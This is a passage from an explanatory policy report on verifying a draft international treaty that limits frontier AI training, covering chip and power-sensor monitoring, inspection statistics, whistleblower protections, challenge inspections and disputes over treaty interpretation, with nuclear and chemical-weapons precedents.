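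| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted, and a small trusted computing cluster for analysis | Some versions could fit existing chips, but the technology needs more development |
| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and a trusted cluster to repeat samples of the work | Could fit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
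| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Protection and incentives for those who report | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what a site does | Access to the people who work there | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Capable intelligence agencies | In use already; other states would find the results hard to check |

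The last three layers are closest to ready because they depend on people and don't need new technology. The first three would give inspectors a much closer view, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until research advances substantially.

Several layers of verification are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each missed a particular violation 30% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But if the same deception fooled all three, the second and third would add nothing.

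Several of these methods support what researchers call compute accounting. The operator records what each chip has done, inspectors verify a sample of the records, and both sides work out whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a forbidden training run. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s running at full speed could perform about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is 1.3% of that, so the accounts would have to balance to within about 1% to rule out a single illegal run. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to estimate the computing and power a given workload should need.

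The most direct way to verify a record is to repeat part of the recorded work and compare the results. Both sides would have to trust the data centre that repeats it, because the operator would be handing over valuable code and data. Scher and Thiergart think such a facility would be very hard to arrange. Repeated runs of the same AI workload can also give slightly different results, so inspectors would have to distinguish harmless variation from signs of a false record.

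It may be easier to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's text takes up very little. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and only a slow link to everything else could still serve users but would contribute little to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and inspectors would never have to see any code.

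They also favour secure processors that sit beside AI chips and compare the contents of the chips' memory with the declared work. Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips. Most of the other mechanisms in their report need years of research, though they stress that inspectors can often do without the missing technology if they have more physical access.

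Under the MIRI draft, if the technical body can't tell whether hardware is doing forbidden work, the owner must switch it off and inspectors must verify that it stays off. This makes the treaty workable with immature verification technology, but chip owners would lose the use of their hardware.

### Tests on real chips

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to identify a state's workloads from power use alone. Two experiments published in 2026 make this approach look more promising.

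For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognisable largely because the chip repeatedly pauses its other calculations to update the model's weights, which changes its power use distinctively.

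The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after showing it the other three. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, until the researchers added another rule that raised the figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

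Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but trained the software only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. The software detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If inspectors leave out legitimate work, constant false alarms soon reveal the mistake, but if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and then test the monitor with training they ran themselves, although Kimpson found that such a test doesn't expose every failure.

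Both experiments used one chip, and neither tested evasion by a government with years to prepare. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines the power use of a whole data centre, but its tests rely on simulated data because real measurements weren't available. A trial in a working data centre, with a capable team trying to fool the sensors, would be much stronger evidence.

### Protecting commercial and military secrets

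Inspectors need to find out whether a developer is following the rules, but the developer does not want them to learn how to copy its model. The same fear of losing secrets was one reason countries never adopted the proposed inspection protocol for biological weapons.

The MIRI draft mostly relies on controlled access. The technical body's inspectors examine code and data under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure connection, and the facility logs what they look at. They can't remove data or storage devices. Sites sensitive for national security may have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties may think this unfair. Military sites are also where rivals would most suspect cheating.

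These protections don't stop the technical body from passing information to the two leading governments, so a French or Indian company would have to trust the US and Chinese governments as well as the inspectors.

Cryptography could reduce how much anyone has to reveal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code computed from the data. Finding different data that give the same hash is practically impossible, and the hash alone doesn't reveal what the data contained.

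The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors keep only its hashes. Later, the inspectors select some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility. Software there checks the data against the rules without showing it to the inspectors. The operator can't substitute different data to pass the check, because the hashes wouldn't match.

The operator might still worry that the device was leaking secrets to the inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues' design therefore splits the optical signal so that the operator receives a copy of everything the inspectors receive. They haven't built the device, but estimate that a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration version in a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre unnoticed, and can't directly detect work whose results stay inside. Inspectors would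 also have to confirm that the data centre had no other outside connection.

Sensors create a similar risk. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design of AI models and even their weights. But Gargiulo and Kulp's own software lost little accuracy when they reduced the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256. A treaty might therefore allow only slower sensors that can recognise training but record less of everything else, if tests confirmed that the remaining signal was safe to share.

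Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power in whoever runs it. They recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing. If a monitoring device can also shut chips down, they recommend requiring several parties to approve its use.

### The odds of finding a violation

Inspectors can't examine every record, so they check a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k checks will find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of the records are false. In that case 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are in total. If only one record in a million were false, the same 3,200 checks would have a 0.3% chance. Random checks are therefore likely to miss a cheater who falsifies a single carefully chosen record, even though they are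 good at exposing widespread cheating.

The same is true of site visits. Suppose parties have declared 500 sites, one site is in violation, and inspectors visit 50 at random each year. They have a 10% chance of visiting the site in violation. If they recognise 90% of the violations they see, they have a 9% chance of catching it that year. If ten sites were in violation, inspectors would have about a 65% chance of visiting at least one of them.

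A 9% risk might deter a company that stood to lose its licence. It would be less likely to deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage, and under the MIRI draft even one success would defeat the treaty's purpose. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring at every declared site. Random visits would still help to check that the cameras and sensors worked.

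### False alarms and the report to the council

Checking every site all the time leads to false alarms. Suppose again that there are 500 sites and one violator, and that a monitoring system flags a violator 90% of the time and an innocent site 1% of the time. These figures are illustrative too. In each round of checks, the 499 innocent sites produce about five false alarms on average, while the violator produces 0.9 of a true one. The chance that a flagged site is the violator is

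0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.99) ≈ 15%.

About 85% of the system's alarms are false, despite its apparent accuracy, because compliant sites far outnumber violating ones. Even if every party complied, it would flag about five sites in each round, or 60 a year if the rounds were monthly.

Monitoring individual chips could produce far more alarms. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but at that rate per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could filter out most of them by responding only when many chips showed the same pattern at once, as they would in a large training run.

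A second check also helps a great deal. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first's, a site that fails both has a 94% chance of being the violator. However, the violator now has two chances to pass, so the probability of catching it falls from 90% to 81%. In practice the errors may well be related, because an unusual but legal workload could produce suspicious readings on both a power sensor and a network tap.

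The institution's staff should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, and operators would probably have a convincing explanation for most flags. If the explanation wasn't convincing, the staff would report a suspicion to the council, along with the evidence and any innocent explanations they couldn't rule out. Somebody would then have to inspect the site more closely, decide what the rule meant if that was unclear, and settle any dispute with the state over the facts.

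A report that finds no violations also needs careful interpretation, because its scope depends on how much the inspectors could see. Each year, the IAEA concludes that all nuclear material in some states remained in peaceful use, but for other states it concludes only that the declared material did. An AI inspectorate might likewise be confident that a country's declared chips were used as their owners claimed, without knowing whether the country had others.

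### Computing that nobody has declared

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and found no diversion of the material there. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly at the same complex as those facilities. Inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors broader access in states that accept it.

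How easily an AI inspectorate could find undeclared sites depends mainly on their size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling systems. In the test they rely on, software searching satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

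These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. They also caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The MIRI draft requires inspectors to find much smaller sites than that. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, aren't sure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

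A more permissive treaty would be easier to verify. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, and a training run of that size would take 10,000 H100s more than three years. The MIRI draft's low ceiling leaves a wider margin of safety if inspectors can enforce it, but also makes it much easier to violate the treaty in secret.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart think this may force inspectors to monitor even relatively small data centres. As algorithms improve, violators will need fewer chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that some training could eventually move to consumer hardware, which most inspection schemes do not cover.

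Research on those algorithms is even harder to monitor, because much of it needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review training data for forbidden techniques and scan the use of AI models for signs of restricted research. This would help keep new methods off declared chips, which would probably include those in all the largest data centres. It couldn't stop a secret site from developing and using better algorithms.

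Existing models could do some of this research. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't helping with forbidden research. In 2025 they thought existing models were probably too weak for this to matter much, but that judgement becomes less reliable as AI takes over more of the research.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computing to be the first part of verification to fail, yet most of the proposals they compare focus on controlling known facilities. The chip supply chain offers the best protection, because a secret data centre can't grow if every new chip goes to a declared one. The first clue to chips that have already disappeared would often come from an employee or an intelligence service, and inspectors could follow it up only if they had the right to enter sites the state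 had not declared.

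## Inspections when a violation is suspected

Two existing regimes give inspectors a way to reach undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any party to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The IAEA can request a special inspection under its safeguards agreements to see locations or information that its routine inspections don't cover. Neither has worked as its designers hoped. Challenge inspections have gone unused, and North Korea refused the special inspection that the IAEA requested in 1993.

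### Where suspicions come from

In arms control treaties, "national technical means" of verification are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. The 1972 American–Soviet treaty on missile defences let each side use these to check on the other and barred both from interfering with them. The MIRI draft uses the same language and forbids deliberate concealment, so disguising a data centre's cooling equipment to hide a violation would be a second violation.

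The draft's technical body would have no intelligence service of its own, so it would depend on whatever intelligence governments chose to share. Scher and colleagues note that no international body has ever had an intelligence service as strong as this one would need. They also think it unnecessary, because governments that fear superintelligence will watch each other anyway.

The international body would also depend on people inside secret projects, who may know things that satellites can't detect, such as the purpose of a training run. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for checking many kinds of claim. These methods may suit AI well because few people have the skills to develop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Some of these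 people may be afraid of what they are building.

The MIRI draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, and their family members and close associates. Parties must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution and violence, and confidentiality agreements can't be used to silence a whistleblower. Parties must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents and arrange safe transit. The IAEA's safeguards have no comparable protections.

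Asylum matters most, because a government running a secret project is unlikely to protect the employee who exposes it. One precedent is a 1949 American law that let up to 100 defectors useful to national security settle in the country each year with their immediate families. A whistleblower would still have to leave their own country first. Scher and colleagues also think the 1951 Refugee Convention may need to be amended or supplemented to cover people persecuted for reporting on AI.

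The draft also requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it makes no exception for them in the body's duty to share everything with the American and Chinese governments. On a literal reading, the body would have to send Beijing a Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese laboratory. The engineer could report anonymously, but the details might still reveal who wrote it. A third country that submitted satellite images of a Chinese site would have the same problem. The obvious fix is to exempt sources' identities, and any report about either country, from the duty to share.

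Informants can also lie. An Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story in its case for war in 2003, and he later admitted he had invented it. Asylum gives some people a motive to invent stories, and a cash reward would add another. Scher and colleagues treat payment as optional, partly because it might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

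### North Korea and the use of a member's intelligence

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month, the country declared a small quantity of plutonium, which officials said they had extracted in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from producing it. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the samples didn't match each other or the declared history of the fuel. The analysis suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times and therefore had some it hadn't declared, but couldn't show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

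These results led the agency to look closely at American intelligence about possible waste sites. In September 1992 its officials visited two places and concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside, but American satellite photographs taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping now hid. More photographs showed that another suspected waste site had been covered with earth and planted with trees.

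Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, told the Security Council that waste mattered because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste (IAEA, 1993).

After informal requests failed, Blix formally asked for a special inspection of the two suspected waste sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party. The agency replied that it could not ignore the information, because its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. It added that a site's military status did not exempt it from inspection. The agency offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples. The Board of Governors examined the photographs in a closed session and endorsed the request without a vote.

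The agency could answer the charge of bias because it had its own evidence and had let North Korea explain the discrepancies. Its officials had also tested the intelligence and discarded the part that proved wrong, and the states that had to decide could see the photographs themselves. An AI inspectorate could work the same way. If its register showed that 3,000 chips had left a factory and never reached a declared facility, a tip about an unexplained building with a large power supply would be much stronger evidence than it would be alone. The inspectorate would need its own analysts to check such tips, and a secure way to show council members the evidence without revealing how a government had obtained it.

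North Korea gave notice on 12 March that it would withdraw from the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance, partly because it had denied access to the two sites. The agency did not have to prove that hidden plutonium existed, since refusing the inspection was itself a breach. A clear duty to admit inspectors is therefore useful even when a state ignores it.

The inspection did not take place while it could still have settled the question. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) recounts that North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, but the next year hastily unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that made the fuel's history almost impossible to reconstruct. An October 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme but put off access to the two sites for at least five years. The deal later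 collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Fischer credits the Board with acting quickly but notes that the procedure had proved "very confrontational". The IAEA was cautious about using it afterwards. When Syria stopped cooperating over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007, the agency pressed for access for years without formally demanding a special inspection.

An AI inspectorate would have less time than the IAEA had. Just over seven weeks passed between Blix's formal request and the Board's finding, long enough for 1,000 H100s running at full speed to complete four training runs at the MIRI draft's compute limit.

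### How a chemical weapons challenge inspection works

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the Convention's strict timetable for inspecting a suspected site. The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time. The accusing state must identify the rules it thinks the other party has broken and give the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, so the inspected state may have only 12 hours' warning of their arrival.

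Unless the council votes to stop the inspection, the Director-General chooses a team that includes no nationals of the accusing state or the inspected state. The accusing state may send an observer. If the inspected state turns the observer away, the final report must record the refusal.

The inspectors may still have to wait, because the two sides can argue about the boundary of the site and the inspected state has up to 108 hours after the team enters the country to let it in. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. When the inspectors reach the site, they monitor the exits themselves and can take air and soil samples around the perimeter. They may inspect departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

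Inspections inside the site follow a system called managed access. The inspected state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. It can also have inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it shields is unrelated to chemical weapons. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

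The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The inspected state then sees a draft of the final report and can ask the staff to leave out unrelated secrets. Under the convention text published by the OPCW, the council considers whether anyone broke the convention and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If the accusing state did, the council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

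### Why nobody has used it

In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries simulated a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention at a workshop in Washington. By then the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had never requested an inspection there. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory inspection would influence whether and when a state requested an inspection. He also reports that some officials and analysts worried the procedure would no longer deter violations if it stayed unused.

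States also have alternatives to challenge inspections. The OPCW's Director-General can start an investigation when there are serious allegations that someone has used chemical weapons, and the International Peace Institute (2017) notes that a team can deploy in under 24 hours. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to Syria's weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection first.

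The procedure may have deterred violations simply by existing. But states have made serious accusations without using it, so a lack of suspicion can't fully explain why they haven't used it. Practical difficulty probably doesn't either, because several countries have held successful trial inspections. British officials concluded from theirs that they could allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive.

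Fear of retaliation would be strong under an AI treaty, since the United States and China both have military computing they would want to keep secret from each other. The MIRI draft might make requesting an inspection less awkward, because its council can propose one based on the technical staff's analysis, without any government making a public accusation.

### The MIRI draft's version

The draft's Article X, on challenge inspections, takes the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model but changes most of the details.

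| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A concern about compliance, with the information behind it | Credible information about dangerous AI activities |
| Approval | Automatic unless the council stops it | Consensus of the council |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after inspectors enter the country | 24 hours after the council calls for the inspection |
| Inspectors | Chosen by the Director-General; no nationals of either side | Approved by both the accuser and the accused |
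| Checks at the exits | Vehicles, except private cars | People and vehicles |
| Annual limit | None | 20 in any one party's territory |
| Response to abuse | Council review; the accuser may have to pay | No specific penalty |

The 24-hour deadline is less than a quarter of the time that the chemical weapons rules allow after a team arrives, but digital evidence can disappear much faster. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Someone could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive, or send it abroad in under three minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the disks at a site are encrypted, destroying the key makes their contents unreadable almost at once.

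Hardware is harder to remove than a model, just as nuclear waste is harder to remove than Blix's fistful of plutonium. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips would weigh more than 160 tonnes, without racks and cooling equipment. A large site would probably still contain plenty of evidence after 24 hours. At an undeclared site, finding the chips would be enough to establish a violation, because the draft bans large undeclared clusters whatever they are used for. At a declared site, inspectors would also have their own monitoring records.

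The deadline works badly for small sites and for banned research. A hundred H100s weigh less than two tonnes, so one lorry could carry them away, though guards might see it leave. A research team might need only ordinary computers, which it could wipe within a day. Inspectors would then have to rely on interviews, purchase records, electricity bills and copies of data held elsewhere.

A second weakness is that the 24 hours begin only when the council calls for the inspection. The draft sets no deadline for the council's decision. A suspect with a seat or an ally on the council could learn of the request as soon as it arrived.

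A delay gives an innocent military base time to lock away unrelated secrets. A treaty could allow that and still preserve evidence by requiring the site to cut its outside connections immediately, leave its machines running and delete nothing. A dishonest government might ignore these requirements, but missing logs or freshly wiped disks would then be evidence of a breach. The draft lets officials search people and vehicles on their way out but has no similar rule for data.

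The chemical weapons rules on shielding secrets would also need changing for AI. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects secrets without hiding the chemicals, but at a data centre it could hide the violation. The draft tells inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information but doesn't specify what a state may conceal. A workable rule might let the state hide what is on its screens while inspectors count chips, trace cables and measure power use. If those checks suggested forbidden training, the state would have to let inspectors see the relevant logs in a controlled setting.

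### Approved inspectors and an annual limit

Governments have good reason to want a say in who inspects them. Press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In a frontier AI laboratory, an inspector who understood what was on a whiteboard could learn secrets worth billions of dollars.

A state can also use its right to approve inspectors to delay an inspection. The MIRI draft has the technical body work with parties to maintain lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent most last-minute arguments. But it has no rule against withdrawing approval after an inspection is requested, and no rule for what happens if the 24 hours run out before the two sides agree on a team. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject names on the standing list in advance, but it can't remove anyone from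 the team after receiving notice of an inspection. Adding that rule to the draft would remove most of the opportunity to stall while keeping most of the protection against spies.

The limit of 20 inspections a year also has a reasonable purpose. Without it, a rival could disrupt a country's AI industry with constant accusations and learn something from each visit. However, the limit mainly protects parties other than the United States and China, since those two can already block inspections of their territory.

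The annual limit of 20 inspections could also protect a violator. If a country had 100 equally suspicious buildings and one contained a secret cluster, 20 inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it, provided the chips weren't moved. The limit is the same whether a country has three data centres or thousands. And if inspections went ahead by default, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a violator's allies could use up the year's quota by requesting inspections of harmless sites. The council could raise the limit, but only by consensus.

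The OPCW can make a state pay for an inspection if its request was abusive. This avoids these problems but would hardly deter a great power, which could easily afford it. It might be better to give each state its own small quota of requests, so that one state couldn't use up another's. The technical staff could have a separate reserve for cases in which their own evidence supported the suspicion.

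## Clarifying what the rules mean

Inspectors can establish what a company did and still not know whether the treaty allowed it. Suppose a company downloads an open model that was finished before the MIRI draft took effect, and improves it in twenty training runs of 8 × 10^21 FLOP each, with each run starting from the weights that the previous one produced. Every run is below 10^22 FLOP and needs no permission if counted separately, but together they total 1.6 × 10^23, which is above the draft's ceiling of 10^23 for further training of existing models. The draft has no rule for adding up linked runs, so the same work could be considered either free of oversight or forbidden.

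The hardware limit wouldn't prevent this. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed would finish all twenty runs in about four months, so the company could do the work on chips it never had to declare.

### Words, measurements and surprises

Some ambiguity comes from vague words. The draft restricts research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence but permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery. A chemist's new training method for a drug-discovery model might also make general-purpose models cheaper to train, and she couldn't tell from the word "materially" how large a reduction in cost would make her research restricted.

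"Post-training" is vague too. The draft defines it as training after pre-training, and pre-training as ending when a developer starts adapting the model to particular tasks. But developers often mix task-specific material into the later stages of pre-training. If such a stage took 5 × 10^23 FLOP, it could count as either a legal part of pre-training or a post-training run at five times the limit. The commentary by Scher and colleagues also describes the lower limit as meant for models that predate the agreement, while the article covers all post-training.

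Other ambiguities concern measurement. Chips can calculate with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and calculations with shorter numbers are faster but less exact. A developer who switched from 16 bits to 8 might claim that each operation now counted as half. The draft prevents this by counting either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

It doesn't explain how to convert longer formats, though. A regulator could double the count for 32-bit operations, because the numbers have twice as many bits as 16-bit ones, or multiply it by 15, because an H100 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic about 15 times more slowly than its fastest 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10^23 operations in 32-bit format would be far below the main ceiling of 10^24 by the first method and above it by the second.

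Finally, there are cases that the drafters didn't foresee or couldn't describe in advance. The draft defines training as a process that optimises a model's parameters by searching or learning. Developers can average the parameters of several trained models, which sometimes gives a better model with almost no extra computation. It isn't obvious whether averaging counts as training, or whether the computation used to train all the original models should count towards the new one.

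### The test ban and its disputed measurements

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps preempt disputes over qualitative language, but the cap in one of their precedents, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, didn't prevent a dispute that lasted more than a decade. The treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

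The limit was a political bargain. A negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the delegations left it to their leaders. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower.

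Both sides knew what 150 kilotons meant, but they disagreed about how large the Soviet explosions were. American scientists estimated their size from seismic waves, using a formula of the form

m = A + B log q + c,

where m is the seismic magnitude, q is the explosive yield in kilotons and c is a correction for local geology. They had derived A and B mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. An equally large explosion in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, therefore looked bigger. An American test in Alaska had already exposed the problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula turned an 80-kiloton explosion into one of 300.

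In 1977 scientists advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that the estimates needed a correction, but they recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Legal tests near the limit then looked like violations, and the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations during the 1980s.

Random error in the estimates made the dispute worse. Officials described them as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning a 150-kiloton test would produce an estimate between 75 and 300 kilotons 95% of the time. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union might be testing at 300 kilotons while appearing to comply. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of looking like 150 or less, and an equal chance of looking like more than 600, so a government that planned to cheat couldn't rely on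 the error being in its favour.

The original treaty required the two sides to exchange calibration data, but only after ratification. Each would give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area. The United States didn't ratify it, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so the exchange that would have improved the measurements didn't happen until 1988.

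President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted a different method, burying a cable near the bomb and timing how fast the shock wave crushed it. In August and September 1988 the two governments tried it together on one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. According to press reports, the cables measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the treaty's limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. American officials said the test was below the limit, which was possible because the cable method had an error of about 30%. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurement as well as seismic monitoring, and the treaty entered into force that December.

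The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute was largely spurious, and that officials who opposed a complete test ban used it to stall. Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan, so he wasn't a neutral observer. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as established. Later evidence favours van der Vink and Paine. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of past tests, and seismic estimates for the four that could be checked were all within 30% of those figures.

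The test ban's numerical limit settled what counted as too large a test, but the parties then disagreed about how to measure a test's size. An AI treaty would have an advantage, because the number of chips and their running time put an upper limit on the computation they could have done. However, a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, whereas the FLOP count of a training run depends on conventions about precision and which calculations to include. Each party could run the same test workloads on its own chips and compare the counts. The dispute over the test ban is a reason to do this before the treaty takes effect.

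The test ban also had two provisions that the MIRI draft lacks. The parties agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, while under the draft an unauthorised run that ends 1% over the ceiling is presumed to be an attempt at superintelligence. A companion treaty on nuclear explosions for purposes such as excavation limited explosions detonated as a group to a combined 1,500 kilotons. The draft would need a similar rule to cover the company with twenty linked runs.

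### Reading the text under the Vienna Convention

Without a special procedure, governments would interpret the draft under Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention. Article 31 requires them to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and related agreements all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Governments must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, later practice that shows they agree on it, and other relevant international law. If the parties intended a word to have a special meaning, that meaning applies.

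Later practice can give a text a meaning far from its apparent one. The UN Charter says that a substantive Security Council resolution needs the concurring votes of the permanent members, which seems to let any of them block one by abstaining. But the council's members have long treated a resolution as valid even if a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted that practice in 1971.

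Under Article 32, negotiating records can confirm a meaning reached under Article 31. They can determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Article 33 gives each official language equal authority unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the versions differ and the other rules can't resolve the difference, interpreters must adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. A Chinese text of the MIRI draft could easily create such a problem, since "materially" might be translated as a word meaning "in substance" or one meaning "greatly".

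The draft defines a training run as "any computational process" that optimises parameters, which could describe each of the twenty runs or the whole series. It forbids owners to split up chips to escape the cluster limit but doesn't forbid splitting up training runs, and the company's lawyers would argue that the drafters must have left this out on purpose. A critic would reply that the draft restricts research into training methods designed to evade its thresholds, and that a ceiling anyone can avoid by pausing would defeat the treaty's purpose. The critic probably has the better argument, but nobody could overrule the company's government if it disagreed.

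### Reinterpretation by one party

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Under an attached text, Agreed Statement D, the two sides would discuss specific limits if either later created systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. American officials had told Congress and allied governments that Article V applied to these systems too. That reading would have barred part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop new missile defences, some of them in space.

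On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty "approved and authorized" development and testing of new missile-defence technologies and restricted only their deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* (1986) summarised the government lawyers' argument that the treaty defined missile defences in terms of 1972 technology and that Soviet negotiators had refused an American proposal to ban more exotic weapons.

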